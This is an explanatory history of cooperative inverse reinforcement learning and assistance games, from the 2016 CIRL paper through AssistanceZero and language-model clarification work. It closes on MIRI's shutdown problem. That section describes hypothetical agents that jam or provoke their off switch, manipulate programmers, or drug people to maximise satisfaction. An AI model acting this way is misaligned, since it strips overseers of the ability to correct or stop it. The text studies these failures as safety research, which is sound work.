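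- $r$, the reward function, which gives a number for each combination of state, actions and θ;
- $P_0$, the probabilities of each starting state and each θ, which both players know;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

Before the first move, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, act, and see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, but the robot never observes it, so the human's actions are its only evidence about θ.

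For the robot that brings drinks, Θ could contain only "coffee" and "tea", each equally likely. Delivering the right drink gives both players a reward of 10. The robot gains nothing by drinking coffee itself, unless its owner values that. As before, uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Its owner now also has a reason to teach it, because both do better when the robot knows more.

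Russell summarised the design in three sentences in *AI: The Story So Far*, the slides for a talk he gave two weeks before the paper appeared. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the best evidence about them. These become the shared $r$, the probabilities $P_0$ and the robot's view of the human's actions in the game. A spoken wish also counts as evidence. Russell told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, that what people ask for is "not ground truth", and that a robot of this kind would have queried King Midas's order before carrying it out.

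The definition makes the strong assumptions that the human knows θ from the start and never changes her mind, and that Θ includes the true θ. One of the four reviewers for NIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, found it strange that both players should know the probabilities of θ, and suggested treating $P_0$ as the robot's starting belief. On that reading, the robot can start with inaccurate probabilities and correct them as evidence comes in. But as Filan pointed out in the interview, it cannot recover if the true θ is missing from Θ. A robot that has only considered coffee and tea will never work out that its owner wants water. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said that many of the failures people worry about come from features that the designer left out.

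### Why the robot needs only its belief

Planning for two agents is usually much harder than planning for one if neither can see everything, because each has to guess what the other has seen, what the other thinks it has seen, and so on. The general problem is called a decentralised POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, whom the paper cites, proved in 2000 that no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the case.

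In CIRL, the human sees everything the robot sees and also knows θ, the parameters of the reward function. She can therefore work out exactly what the robot believes instead of having to guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this into a proof by adapting a device from control theory. They imagined a coordinator that sees only what the robot sees and plans for both players. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule to apply to her own θ, such as "if you want coffee, reach for the tin; if you want tea, fill the kettle". Since the coordinator is one agent with partial information, its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The POMDP has |S| × |Θ| states, one for each pair of a world state and a θ, so a kitchen with 20 world states and two possible drinks gives 40.

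Smallwood and Sondik showed in 1973 that the best policy in a POMDP depends only on the current belief. The coordinator's belief is the same as the robot's, so the robot can forget the history and keep only the present state and a probability for each θ. For the noisily rational drinker described earlier, three mornings of coffee and one of tea left an 88% chance that she was a coffee lover. Two mornings of coffee alone would have left the same probability, so the robot should act the same way after either history.

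This easier problem is still large, because the coordinator has to consider every rule it could give the human. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, and the coordinator must combine each with every robot action. Later algorithms cut this computation sharply. One reviewer also called the proof either wrong or unclear, because the robot has to "simulate" a coordinator whose orders include a rule for the human. The problem seems to be the wording, since the robot can compute the whole plan from what it has seen and then carry out its own half.

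A more serious limitation is that both players must follow the same plan. The authors conceded that nobody can program a person to follow a plan, but they thought the solutions might help train people as teachers.

The best plan may be an odd one. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of a person in a small maze who stops treating it as a maze and uses her moves to spell out her reward function in binary. A robot that reads the code correctly can learn everything about her goals, but one that misreads it may do the opposite of what she wants. Imitation conveys less information, but a misunderstanding should do less harm because imitation relies only on people doing roughly what they like and rarely making their worst mistakes.

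### Paperclips and staples

The paper's main worked example is small enough to solve by hand. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human first makes two items: two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely.

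The robot will learn nothing more about θ after the human's move, so it should act as if θ equalled the average of its belief. For example, if the robot knows that the human makes two staples whenever θ is below ⅓, and it sees two staples, it should act as if θ were ⅙.

If the human acts as IRL assumes an expert would, she takes the most reward available on her own turn. She makes two staples if θ is below ½, two paperclips if it is above ½, and one of each only if it is exactly ½. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. Ninety staples are then worth an expected 67.5 and fifty of each are worth 50, so it makes ninety staples. If it sees one of each, it makes fifty of each.

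| Human makes | Robot makes | Together | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

If θ is 0.49, she very slightly prefers staples. As an expert she makes two of them, worth 1.02 instead of the 1 she would get from one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50, so she loses 4.1 on the robot's turn after gaining only 0.02 on her own.

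A human who thinks ahead compares the rows of the table. Two staples are best when 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, which means θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446). Two paperclips are best when θ is above 51/92 (about 0.554). Between those values she should make one of each. The robot has no reason to change its responses. If it sees two staples, it now infers an average θ of about 0.22, which still favours making 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers an average of ½, where 50 of each is better than 90 of either. Each player's policy is therefore the best reply to the other's. The human's policy now differs from the expert's, which is what the authors set out to prove.

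If all values of θ are equally likely, the expert and her robot expect to earn

$$2\int_0^{1/2} 92(1-\theta)\,d\theta = 69,$$

and teaching adds

$$2\int_{41/92}^{1/2}\bigl(51-92(1-\theta)\bigr)\,d\theta = \frac{25}{92} \approx 0.27.$$

This is an improvement of 0.4%. Teaching changes the outcome in only about 11% of cases, where it adds 2.5 on average. The theorem is only that such games exist, so any gain above zero would prove it. The example is not evidence that teaching matters much in practice.

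It also doesn't show that teaching is weak. If the robot knew θ exactly, the pair would expect 69.28, so teaching captures about 98% of what better information could add. The robot has to choose only once among three products, and it can already infer nearly everything it needs for that choice from the expert's two staples.

Another reviewer asked whether the result depended on giving the human and the robot different abilities, and in this example it does. The robot makes 100 items if it mixes and 90 if it doesn't, while the human makes two either way. If the robot had only the human's three options, it could never do better than by copying her, and she would have no reason to teach it.

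### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a grid where the human and the robot can each move north, south, east or west, or stay put. The reward at each square depends on how near it is to certain fixed points, and θ is a list of weights, one for each point, which the researchers drew at random between −1 and 1. In the first half of the game, the human steers and the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and steers itself, so copying the human's path is not enough.

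The "human" was a program. In one condition it acted as an expert and collected as much reward as it could along the way. In the other it chose its path τ by a rule that approximates the best way to teach:

$$\tau^{H} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; \phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\rVert^{2}$$

$\phi(\tau)$ adds up how near the path τ comes to each fixed point, so the first term is the reward earned during the lesson. $\phi_\theta$ is the average value of φ that the robot would expect from someone with preferences θ. The second term penalises paths that would mislead the robot about those preferences, and η sets the balance between the two terms. On a map with two good areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there. The teacher visited both, and the robot learned the map's rewards much more accurately as a result.

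The full test compared the expert's and the teacher's demonstrations with 3 weights and with 10, using the same 500 random reward functions for both in each condition. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method from 2008. The main measure was regret, the reward lost by acting on the inferred θ instead of the true one. The two secondary measures were the distance between the inferred and true θ, and the difference between the behaviour each would imply. Teaching did better on all three measures, with F statistics above 962 and p below 0.0001. The measures were only loosely related (Cronbach's α was 0.47), which makes their agreement more convincing than if they were closely correlated. On the two secondary measures, the advantage was larger with 3 weights than with 10, probably because there was less to teach.

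A follow-up varied how competent the robot assumed its teacher to be, using a parameter λ that works like β in the formula for noisy choices. Regret was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same path, so the robot cannot tell from the demonstration which one the teacher has.

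The tiny p-values mean less than they would in a study of people, since the authors could simulate as many cases as they liked. A bigger limitation is that the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few robot owners would. One reviewer wanted an experiment with real data before believing that the model was useful. Another asked whether the result came from allowing only one demonstration. It may have, at least in part, because an expert who started from several corners of the map would probably have shown the robot both good areas without trying to teach. The experiment supports the claim that an informed teacher can beat an expert when lessons are short, but it provides no evidence about how real people teach.

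### Where the paper came from

Two of the four reviewers thought the theory fairly straightforward, and one of them wrote that the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the new model was. The model's origin is therefore more interesting than that of the proofs.

Each author had worked on a related problem. Russell and Abbeel had worked on IRL, and the rule for choosing a teaching path relies on a result from Abbeel's 2004 paper with Ng, that policies which visit the same features in the same amounts earn the same reward. Dragan had studied the reverse of this teaching problem with Siddhartha Srinivasa, in work on robots that move so that people can easily tell what they are about to do. Hadfield-Menell had spent the early part of his PhD on motion planning, where, he told Filan, he had to make sure himself that the tests and simulations matched what he actually wanted.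 CIRL includes this informal part of a researcher's work in the problem it defines.

The 26 works in the main reference list come mostly from the same fields. Nine are about IRL or closely related topics. The coordinator device comes from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, who study decentralised control. Alan Fern and colleagues had already modelled an assistant that helps a user whose goal it cannot see, but their user did not adapt to the assistant. Four papers are about teaching, which computer scientists had studied since the early 1990s by asking how few examples a learner needs. In one of these, from 2012, Cakmak and Lopes chose demonstrations for an IRL learner, which is very close to the grid experiment.

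Three more works are about the principal-agent problem in economics and management. One is Steven Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding one thing while hoping for another, as when universities reward grades but hope for knowledge. Unlike a worker under contract, the robot in CIRL has no wishes of its own, so the only part of the problem that remains is the difference in knowledge between the robot and the human.

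Two of the references, Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, are about dangerous machines in general. The authors returned to Wiener's warning in their last paragraph. Bostrom had popularized the idea of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and the office supplies in the worked example may allude to it. The reference list includes nothing by MIRI.

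Hadfield-Menell certainly knew MIRI's work by then. On 8 June, the day before he and his co-authors posted the CIRL paper, he gave a talk, *The Off Switch*, that took its definition of corrigibility from a paper by Nate Soares and others at MIRI. Since he cited MIRI there, the simplest explanation for its absence from the CIRL paper is that he and his co-authors had not used its results. But a reference list is better evidence of which methods researchers used than of what motivated them, and Hadfield-Menell also told Filan that part of the motivation for CIRL could not have got through peer review in 2015.

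The idea is at least nine months older than the paper. The technical abstract for Russell's grant, in the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*, describes the core of the project as "a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning". It also mentions that humans and machines have different actions available, as they do in the paperclip example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, most projects in that round were to start by September 2015. Russell had expressed the broader aim earlier, arguing in a March 2015 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, that AI should be "provably aligned" with human values.

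Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the Future of Life Institute's grants, so money from the effective altruist world did support the work. But Russell had already described the method when he applied for that money, so it is hard to argue that the funding gave him the idea. The Puerto Rico conference came before the grant round, and a conversation there could have influenced him.

The paper's acknowledgements also list funding from DARPA, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which works on self-driving cars, and the National Science Foundation, which paid for Hadfield-Menell's fellowship. They mention CHAI too. The centre had not yet opened in June, so the authors probably added the mention when they revised the paper for the December conference.

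Few people outside the group had an obvious chance to shape the work while it was under way. According to Kumar, about twenty PhD students from several disciplines and five undergraduates took Russell and Dragan's course that spring. They may have discussed the ideas, but none of them is an author. The other opportunity was the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held at MIRI's office in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June. Russell gave the opening talk, and his slides already contained the definition of CIRL and the comparison between the expert's path and the teacher's, so the main results existed before the colloquium began. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the paper and Hadfield-Menell's talk had "inspired lots of interest and discussion" there, so in this case the ideas spread from the university to MIRI's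 circle.

On 16 June, Andrew Critch spoke at the same colloquium about cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. The programme lists him under MIRI. Neither he nor the PhD students who arrived that autumn had joined CHAI when the paper came out.

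## Solving assistance games and modelling real people

The 2016 CIRL paper left two practical problems unsolved. Its method required too much computation for all but tiny games, and its solutions were best only if the human followed her part of the plan perfectly. Fisac and Gates were among the first to work on these problems.

### A cook who teaches

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), Fisac, Gates and eight other Berkeley researchers used a more realistic model of the person in the assistance game. Fisac and Sastry worked on control and Dragan on robots, while Gates and Griffiths studied how people think.

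They began with the reason planning for two players is hard: each player has to guess what the other believes, including what the other believes about their own beliefs, and so on without end. CIRL avoids this regress by letting both players agree on a plan beforehand, but a cook and a new kitchen robot cannot do that.

In 2014, Griffiths and two other cognitive scientists, Shafto and Goodman, had published a model of teaching that resolves this regress. In the model, a teacher picks examples for a learner. The teacher is "pedagogic", which means that she chooses examples according to what the learner will conclude from them. The learner is "pragmatic" and treats each example as a deliberate hint. The regress ends at a fixed point, where the teacher's choices suit the way the learner interprets them, and that interpretation is correct given how she chooses. Fisac and colleagues changed only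 the teacher's aim. In their version, the human's goal is to get dinner made, and she teaches the robot only when that helps her achieve it.

Let $Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ be the total reward the pair can expect in state $s$ if the human wants θ, the robot's belief is $b$, and they take actions $a_H$ and $a_R$. The human is noisily rational, and the robot uses her choice probabilities to update its belief:

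$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; \theta)\bigr), \qquad b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The robot then takes the action with the highest expected Q. In ordinary IRL, Q covers only what the human could achieve by acting as an expert. Here it also includes the help she will get later because of what her action taught the robot. The definition is circular because Q depends on how the robot's belief changes, and the rule for updating that belief contains Q. The paper's method works backwards from the last step and finds a fixed point at each step. It assumes that the human can work out the robot's belief from its behaviour.

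They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Both players can chop, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example the human wants soup, the robot initially expects salad, and the human waits on the second turn. A robot using ordinary IRL never infers that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but helps her make soup, because it infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach.

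With four recipes, all equally likely at the start, the pair made the right meal this often:

| Human's reliability | Ordinary IRL | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps very little when the human acts almost at random. The 97% is also a best case, because the simulated human behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

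A real pair might also settle on different conventions. Suppose the human can press a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object. Pressing red to ask for the red object works, but so does pressing red to ask for the blue one, as long as both players expect it. The paper noted that people usually converge on the obvious convention, but its model did not explain how.

### What the solver can skip

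A year later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) greatly reduced the computation needed to solve the games. All six authors were in Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and all of them except Russell had worked on the simulated kitchen.

The imaginary coordinator in the CIRL proof has to consider every rule it could give the human. Most of these rules are absurd, such as "if you want coffee, make tea". But the human knows her own goal and sees everything the robot sees. Each plan for the robot specifies how it would respond to each of her actions, so the solver can compute her best action for each goal directly and ignore every other rule.

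A Bellman update is the step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values one step later. Let σ be a robot plan that starts with action $a_R$ and continues with plan $v(a_H)$ after the human does $a_H$. Its value in state $s$, which here includes the human's goal, is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a_H, a_R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')$$

The maximum stands for the human's choice. The number of options at each step falls from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|$ to $|A^R|$, and the solver still provably finds the best plan.

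With two ingredients and two recipes, the solving time fell from 4.4 seconds to 0.07. With three recipes it fell from 395 seconds to 0.11, a speed-up of about 3,500 times. The old method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved six in 0.31 seconds. In the three-recipe game, where the human has three possible actions, the theorem guarantees only a 27-fold (3³) saving per step. The rest of the speed-up probably comes from savings that compound, because each step builds its plans from those of the step before.

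The update can also model imperfect people. If it averages over the human's likely actions instead of taking the maximum, it works for any human whose choice probabilities depend on her Q-values, whether she is perfectly or noisily rational. It doesn't cover someone who makes coffee from habit, regardless of its value to her, and it still assumes that the human considers how the robot will respond.

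The solutions again involved teaching. In a game where the human and robot make either a sandwich or a soup, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes. One who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn, because adding an ingredient common to both would not show the robot which she wants. In simulations with four recipes, the human and robot succeeded more than 90% of the time if she taught in this way. If she acted as ordinary IRL assumes, they succeeded about 70% of the time when she was rational and 40% when she was not.

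In 2026, Russell returned to the difficulty of computing these solutions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game that the same human and assistant play many times while the human's preferences change, and gave the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for such games. In the long run, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. The guarantee depends on two conditions that a real household would not meet. The assistant must see the reward after each round, which a CIRL robot never does, and the human must follow an algorithm too.

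### Do people teach?

Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot study with real people and found some signs that people teach, but called this evidence very preliminary. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examined what happens when a robot expects a person to teach it and the person does not. Their human data came from an experiment on teaching that Ho and colleagues published in 2016. Milli had trained in computer science at Berkeley.

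Suppose a robot watches someone walk through a park to learn whether it may step on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a "literal" person, who is just walking, uses both equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially considers it equally likely that grass is allowed or forbidden, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. If it assumes she is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden, which may well be wrong.

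Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where the players share a payoff. Call a robot literal if it expects a literal human. Let $U_{PL}$ be the payoff when a pedagogic human meets a literal robot, and label the other pairs the same way, human first, with P also standing for the pragmatic robot. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to the kind of human it is designed for. The middle step holds because teaching a literal robot does at least as well as not teaching it. A literal robot paired with a human who teaches therefore never does worse than a pragmatic robot paired with a literal human.

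In the experiment, sixty people moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or carrying a penalty. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others also earned the points a learner scored after watching them. The literal robot inferred the penalties more accurately than the pragmatic robot from both groups, although the difference was not significant for the people trying to teach. This was surprising, because the pedagogic model was fitted to these people and predicted their actions fairly well. Milli and Dragan suspected that people vary in how much they teach, which reduces the pragmatic robot's accuracy more. Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was did not help.

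Fisac, by then at Princeton, defended the pragmatic robot in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026). The paper described a building task in which two blocks are already stacked and the human and the robot each add one. The "wide" design needs both new blocks beside the stack, and the "tall" design needs one beside it and one on top. If the literal robot initially gives the wide design less than a one-in-three chance, nothing the human does can get it built. When she puts her block beside the stack, the robot still assigns the tall design a higher probability and puts its own block on top. A pragmatic robot takes a block beside the stack to mean "wide" and a block on top to mean "tall", so she can get either design built.

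The researchers proved that when every goal has its own signal and signalling costs nothing, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible play. This takes about as much computation as solving the game when the goal is known. They also argued that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more to what they do.

Their example also shows a drawback of this control. Suppose that one person in ten wants the wide design, a correct building is worth 2 and a wrong one 0, and nobody is trying to teach. The literal robot always builds the tall design and scores 1.8 on average. The pragmatic robot satisfies everyone who wants the wide design but misreads half of those who want the tall one, so it averages only 1.1. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's inequality. A designer who cares most about people with unusual goals might still prefer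 the pragmatic robot.

### People who are still learning what they like

CIRL assumes that the human knows her own preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops that assumption. Chan, who had studied computer science, logic and economics, wrote it with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa, a roboticist at the University of Washington.

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the household version, drinks take the place of the slot machines. Each morning the owner asks for a drink, the robot serves either that drink or a different one, and she finds out how much she likes it. The robot sees what she asks for but not how much she enjoys what it serves. Regret is the total enjoyment she loses by not getting the best drink every time.

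If the person already knows what she likes and asks for it more often than for anything else, the robot can serve her most frequent request, and its expected regret stays finite however long this continues. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the learner has to discover the best option, regret grows at least logarithmically with time.

The same robot can fail if she is still learning. Suppose she knows how good coffee is, has yet to try tea, and always asks for whichever has been better so far. One bad cup of tea can put her off it. She then keeps asking for coffee, so the robot keeps serving it, and neither discovers that tea is better on average. This provably happens with positive probability, so the average regret does not fall to zero. A better robot would serve each drink as a test at ever longer intervals. It would eventually settle on the best drink, provided she asks most often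 for the one with the best record.

The paper's most surprising result is that a person who learns badly alone may do better with a robot than a more skilful learner whose choices reveal less. Under a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, the owner asks for the same drink after a good one and picks another at random after a bad one. On her own, she keeps getting inferior drinks for ever. But if every drink is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each request exactly how she liked the last one. It then knows as much as she does and can follow the best possible learning strategy.

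Simulations with four options and fifty rounds supported this. Win-stay-lose-shift with assistance had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. When the simulated person usually chose the best option so far and occasionally experimented, a robot that modelled this correctly raised her total reward by 2.1, while one that assumed she already knew her preferences lowered it by almost 4. All the people in these tests were simple programs, and the paper called for research on how real people learn. CHAI researchers, including Shah, also tried to learn people's biases from data.

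### The objection from deep learning

These games were tiny, and by the early 2020s most AI research concerned large neural networks. Some critics concluded that assistance games were mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

Shah's view is the strongest argument for this, although he does not accept the conclusion. He distinguishes what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from how to make it do that, which he considers the more urgent problem. The solvers above require a list of everything a user might want and a description of how users behave, and developers of large models cannot write either. Chatbots also turned out much like the assistants that the theory recommends, but Shah doubts that CIRL had much to do with it.

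Shah still thinks deep learning and assistance games are compatible, since deep learning can solve the games, and he and others at CHAI have used it to do so. He now works on other problems and describes himself as mildly against further work on assistance games.

Filan objected to the evidence for the stronger claim. A critic had cited Shah and Alex Turner, the former CHAI intern, as believing that the games were mostly irrelevant. Filan found that neither citation supported this, and one of the cited reviews even described a version of CIRL that used deep learning. Shah agreed that the critic had misrepresented him. But when Filan asked Turner, he said he was moderately confident that the games were mostly irrelevant.

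Hadfield-Menell had made a more modest claim for the games in 2021, telling Filan that they were "first and foremost" a tool of analysis, for stating assumptions about value alignment precisely and studying what follows from them. He thought that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because nobody could yet track uncertainty about human goals well enough in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He saw the theory as a reason to invest in better ways of estimating that uncertainty. He also expected nearer-term benefits, such as recommendation systems that pursue richer goals than clicks. If the games are mainly for analysis, it matters less that engineers do not use them directly, but their value depends on whether the analysis leads to better systems.

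### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues gave a more direct answer by solving a large assistance game with deep learning. All eight authors were at Berkeley. They included Russell and Dragan, and none of the other six was among the nineteen early recruits. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work through a grant to CHAI.

Their assistant helps a player build a house in a world based on the video game Minecraft, without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Both players gain a point when either makes a correct change and lose a point when either makes a wrong one.

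The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it contributed only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warned could teach it to stop the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network has four outputs:

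- the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house;
- the human's likely next action;
- promising actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come.

The search tries sequences of moves, using the network's first output to estimate the reward and its second to simulate the human. The network then trains on the results. It predicts the house one position at a time, without listing all the possible houses. With a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158. The pair finished 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the human alone.

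The simulated human also had to resemble a real one. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models with their behaviour. Models that maximised reward, including one that was approximately noisily rational, predicted people's actions far worse than the rest. These reward-maximising models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions best but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with some planning came closest to people overall, so the researchers used it. The noisy rationality of CHAI's early papers described people poorly, at least in this task.

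AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, compared with 3% for an assistant trained more like a commercial chatbot. The chatbot-style assistant had first learned to predict a simulated builder, then to imitate an expert human assistant. Real participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the chatbot-style assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it often removed the remaining wrong blocks after they broke one or two.

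The comparison somewhat favoured AssistanceZero, because the imitator had only about nine sessions of expert help to learn from. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and training favours the kind they prefer, because they thought single moves in Minecraft, such as a step to the left, would be hard to judge. Their larger claim, that assistance games could replace RLHF, therefore remains untested.

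### From Minecraft to language models

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested how to apply the method to chatbots. Messages would be the actions, and written task descriptions would be the possible goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions. If the judge knew the real goal, the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user.

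Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a related system called REVOIR, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They worked in Singapore and Oxford, so the idea had spread well beyond Berkeley. REVOIR needs no extra training. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the improvement is worth more than the user's time, much as the household robot did when it asked about coffee and tea.

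On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked. In a separate question-answering task where users could easily correct mistakes, REVOIR often answered first instead of asking. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as they reasoned more.

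Language models played the users in these tests. REVOIR's model of the user differed from the one in the test, which made its task more realistic, but neither was a person. An assistant trained against simulated users, as Laidlaw and colleagues proposed, may also adapt to a narrow range of conversations and then fail with real people, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

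Dragan has also worked on a method that relies less on guessing what people want. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained an assistant to increase its user's ability to bring about the changes she wants, and to leave important decisions to her. They used only existing text, with no human ratings. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the alternative, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher.

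## The off-switch game and MIRI's shutdown problem

A household robot that is unsure what its owner wants has a reason to ask before acting. "The Off-Switch Game," a November 2016 paper by the same four researchers as the CIRL paper, argued that this uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Of CHAI's early results, this one has the clearest link to MIRI, which had already formulated the off switch as a mathematical problem but had not managed to solve it.

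### The shutdown problem

A robot can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. If it is rewarded for delivering coffee, it gets no reward while it is off, so it does better if nobody can press the switch. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute asked how to build an agent that lacks this incentive.

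They called an agent "corrigible" if it does at least four things:

- it tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- it does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault;
- it preserves their ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

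One of the two quick fixes they rejected was to penalise the agent for deceiving its programmers or blocking the button. They expected a clever agent to search for tricks the penalties did not cover, and thought it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search at all, even if the search fails. They compared adding the penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread.

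The other was to make the agent uncertain about its own utility function, which serves the same purpose as a reward function. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. If it does something alarming, they expect to correct it by showing that they are dissatisfied. The agent might instead investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, start drugging people, and resist anyone who tries to turn it off. The programmers' mistake was the instruction to maximise satisfaction, which the agent does not doubt, even though it is uncertain about what satisfies people.

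The shutdown problem is a small test case for corrigibility. The agent has a shutdown button and two utility functions, $U_N$ for normal work and $U_S$ for shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, but has no reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also make sure that any machines it builds obey the button, and should do its normal work unless someone presses it.

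Whether the robot interferes with its shutdown button depends on the size of the shutdown reward. Suppose the robot earns 10 for delivering coffee, its owner presses the button on half of all mornings, and the robot loses 1 if it jams the button or provokes her into pressing it. If shutting down earns 2, the robot averages 6 by leaving the button alone and 9 by jamming it, so it jams it. If shutting down earns 20, the robot averages 15 by leaving the button alone and 19 by provoking her, so it provokes her. It does neither only when the shutdown reward is around 10.

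Armstrong had proposed keeping the two sides equal automatically, a method called utility indifference. The LessWrong page *Utility indifference* credits an earlier report of his with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent takes a first action $a_1$, sees whether anyone presses the button, and then acts again. If nobody presses, its utility is $U_N$. If somebody does, its utility is $U_S + f(a_1)$, where

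$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, so it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. But they proved that it also chooses its first action exactly as if nobody will ever press the button. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to make them stop on command.

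The adjustment also rewards the agent for arranging to have its button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that simply watching the toss is worth 5 on average. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, heads becomes the only outcome without a press. The agent therefore values this plan at 10 and builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press it. The researchers concluded that the problem was still wide open.

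### Three moves

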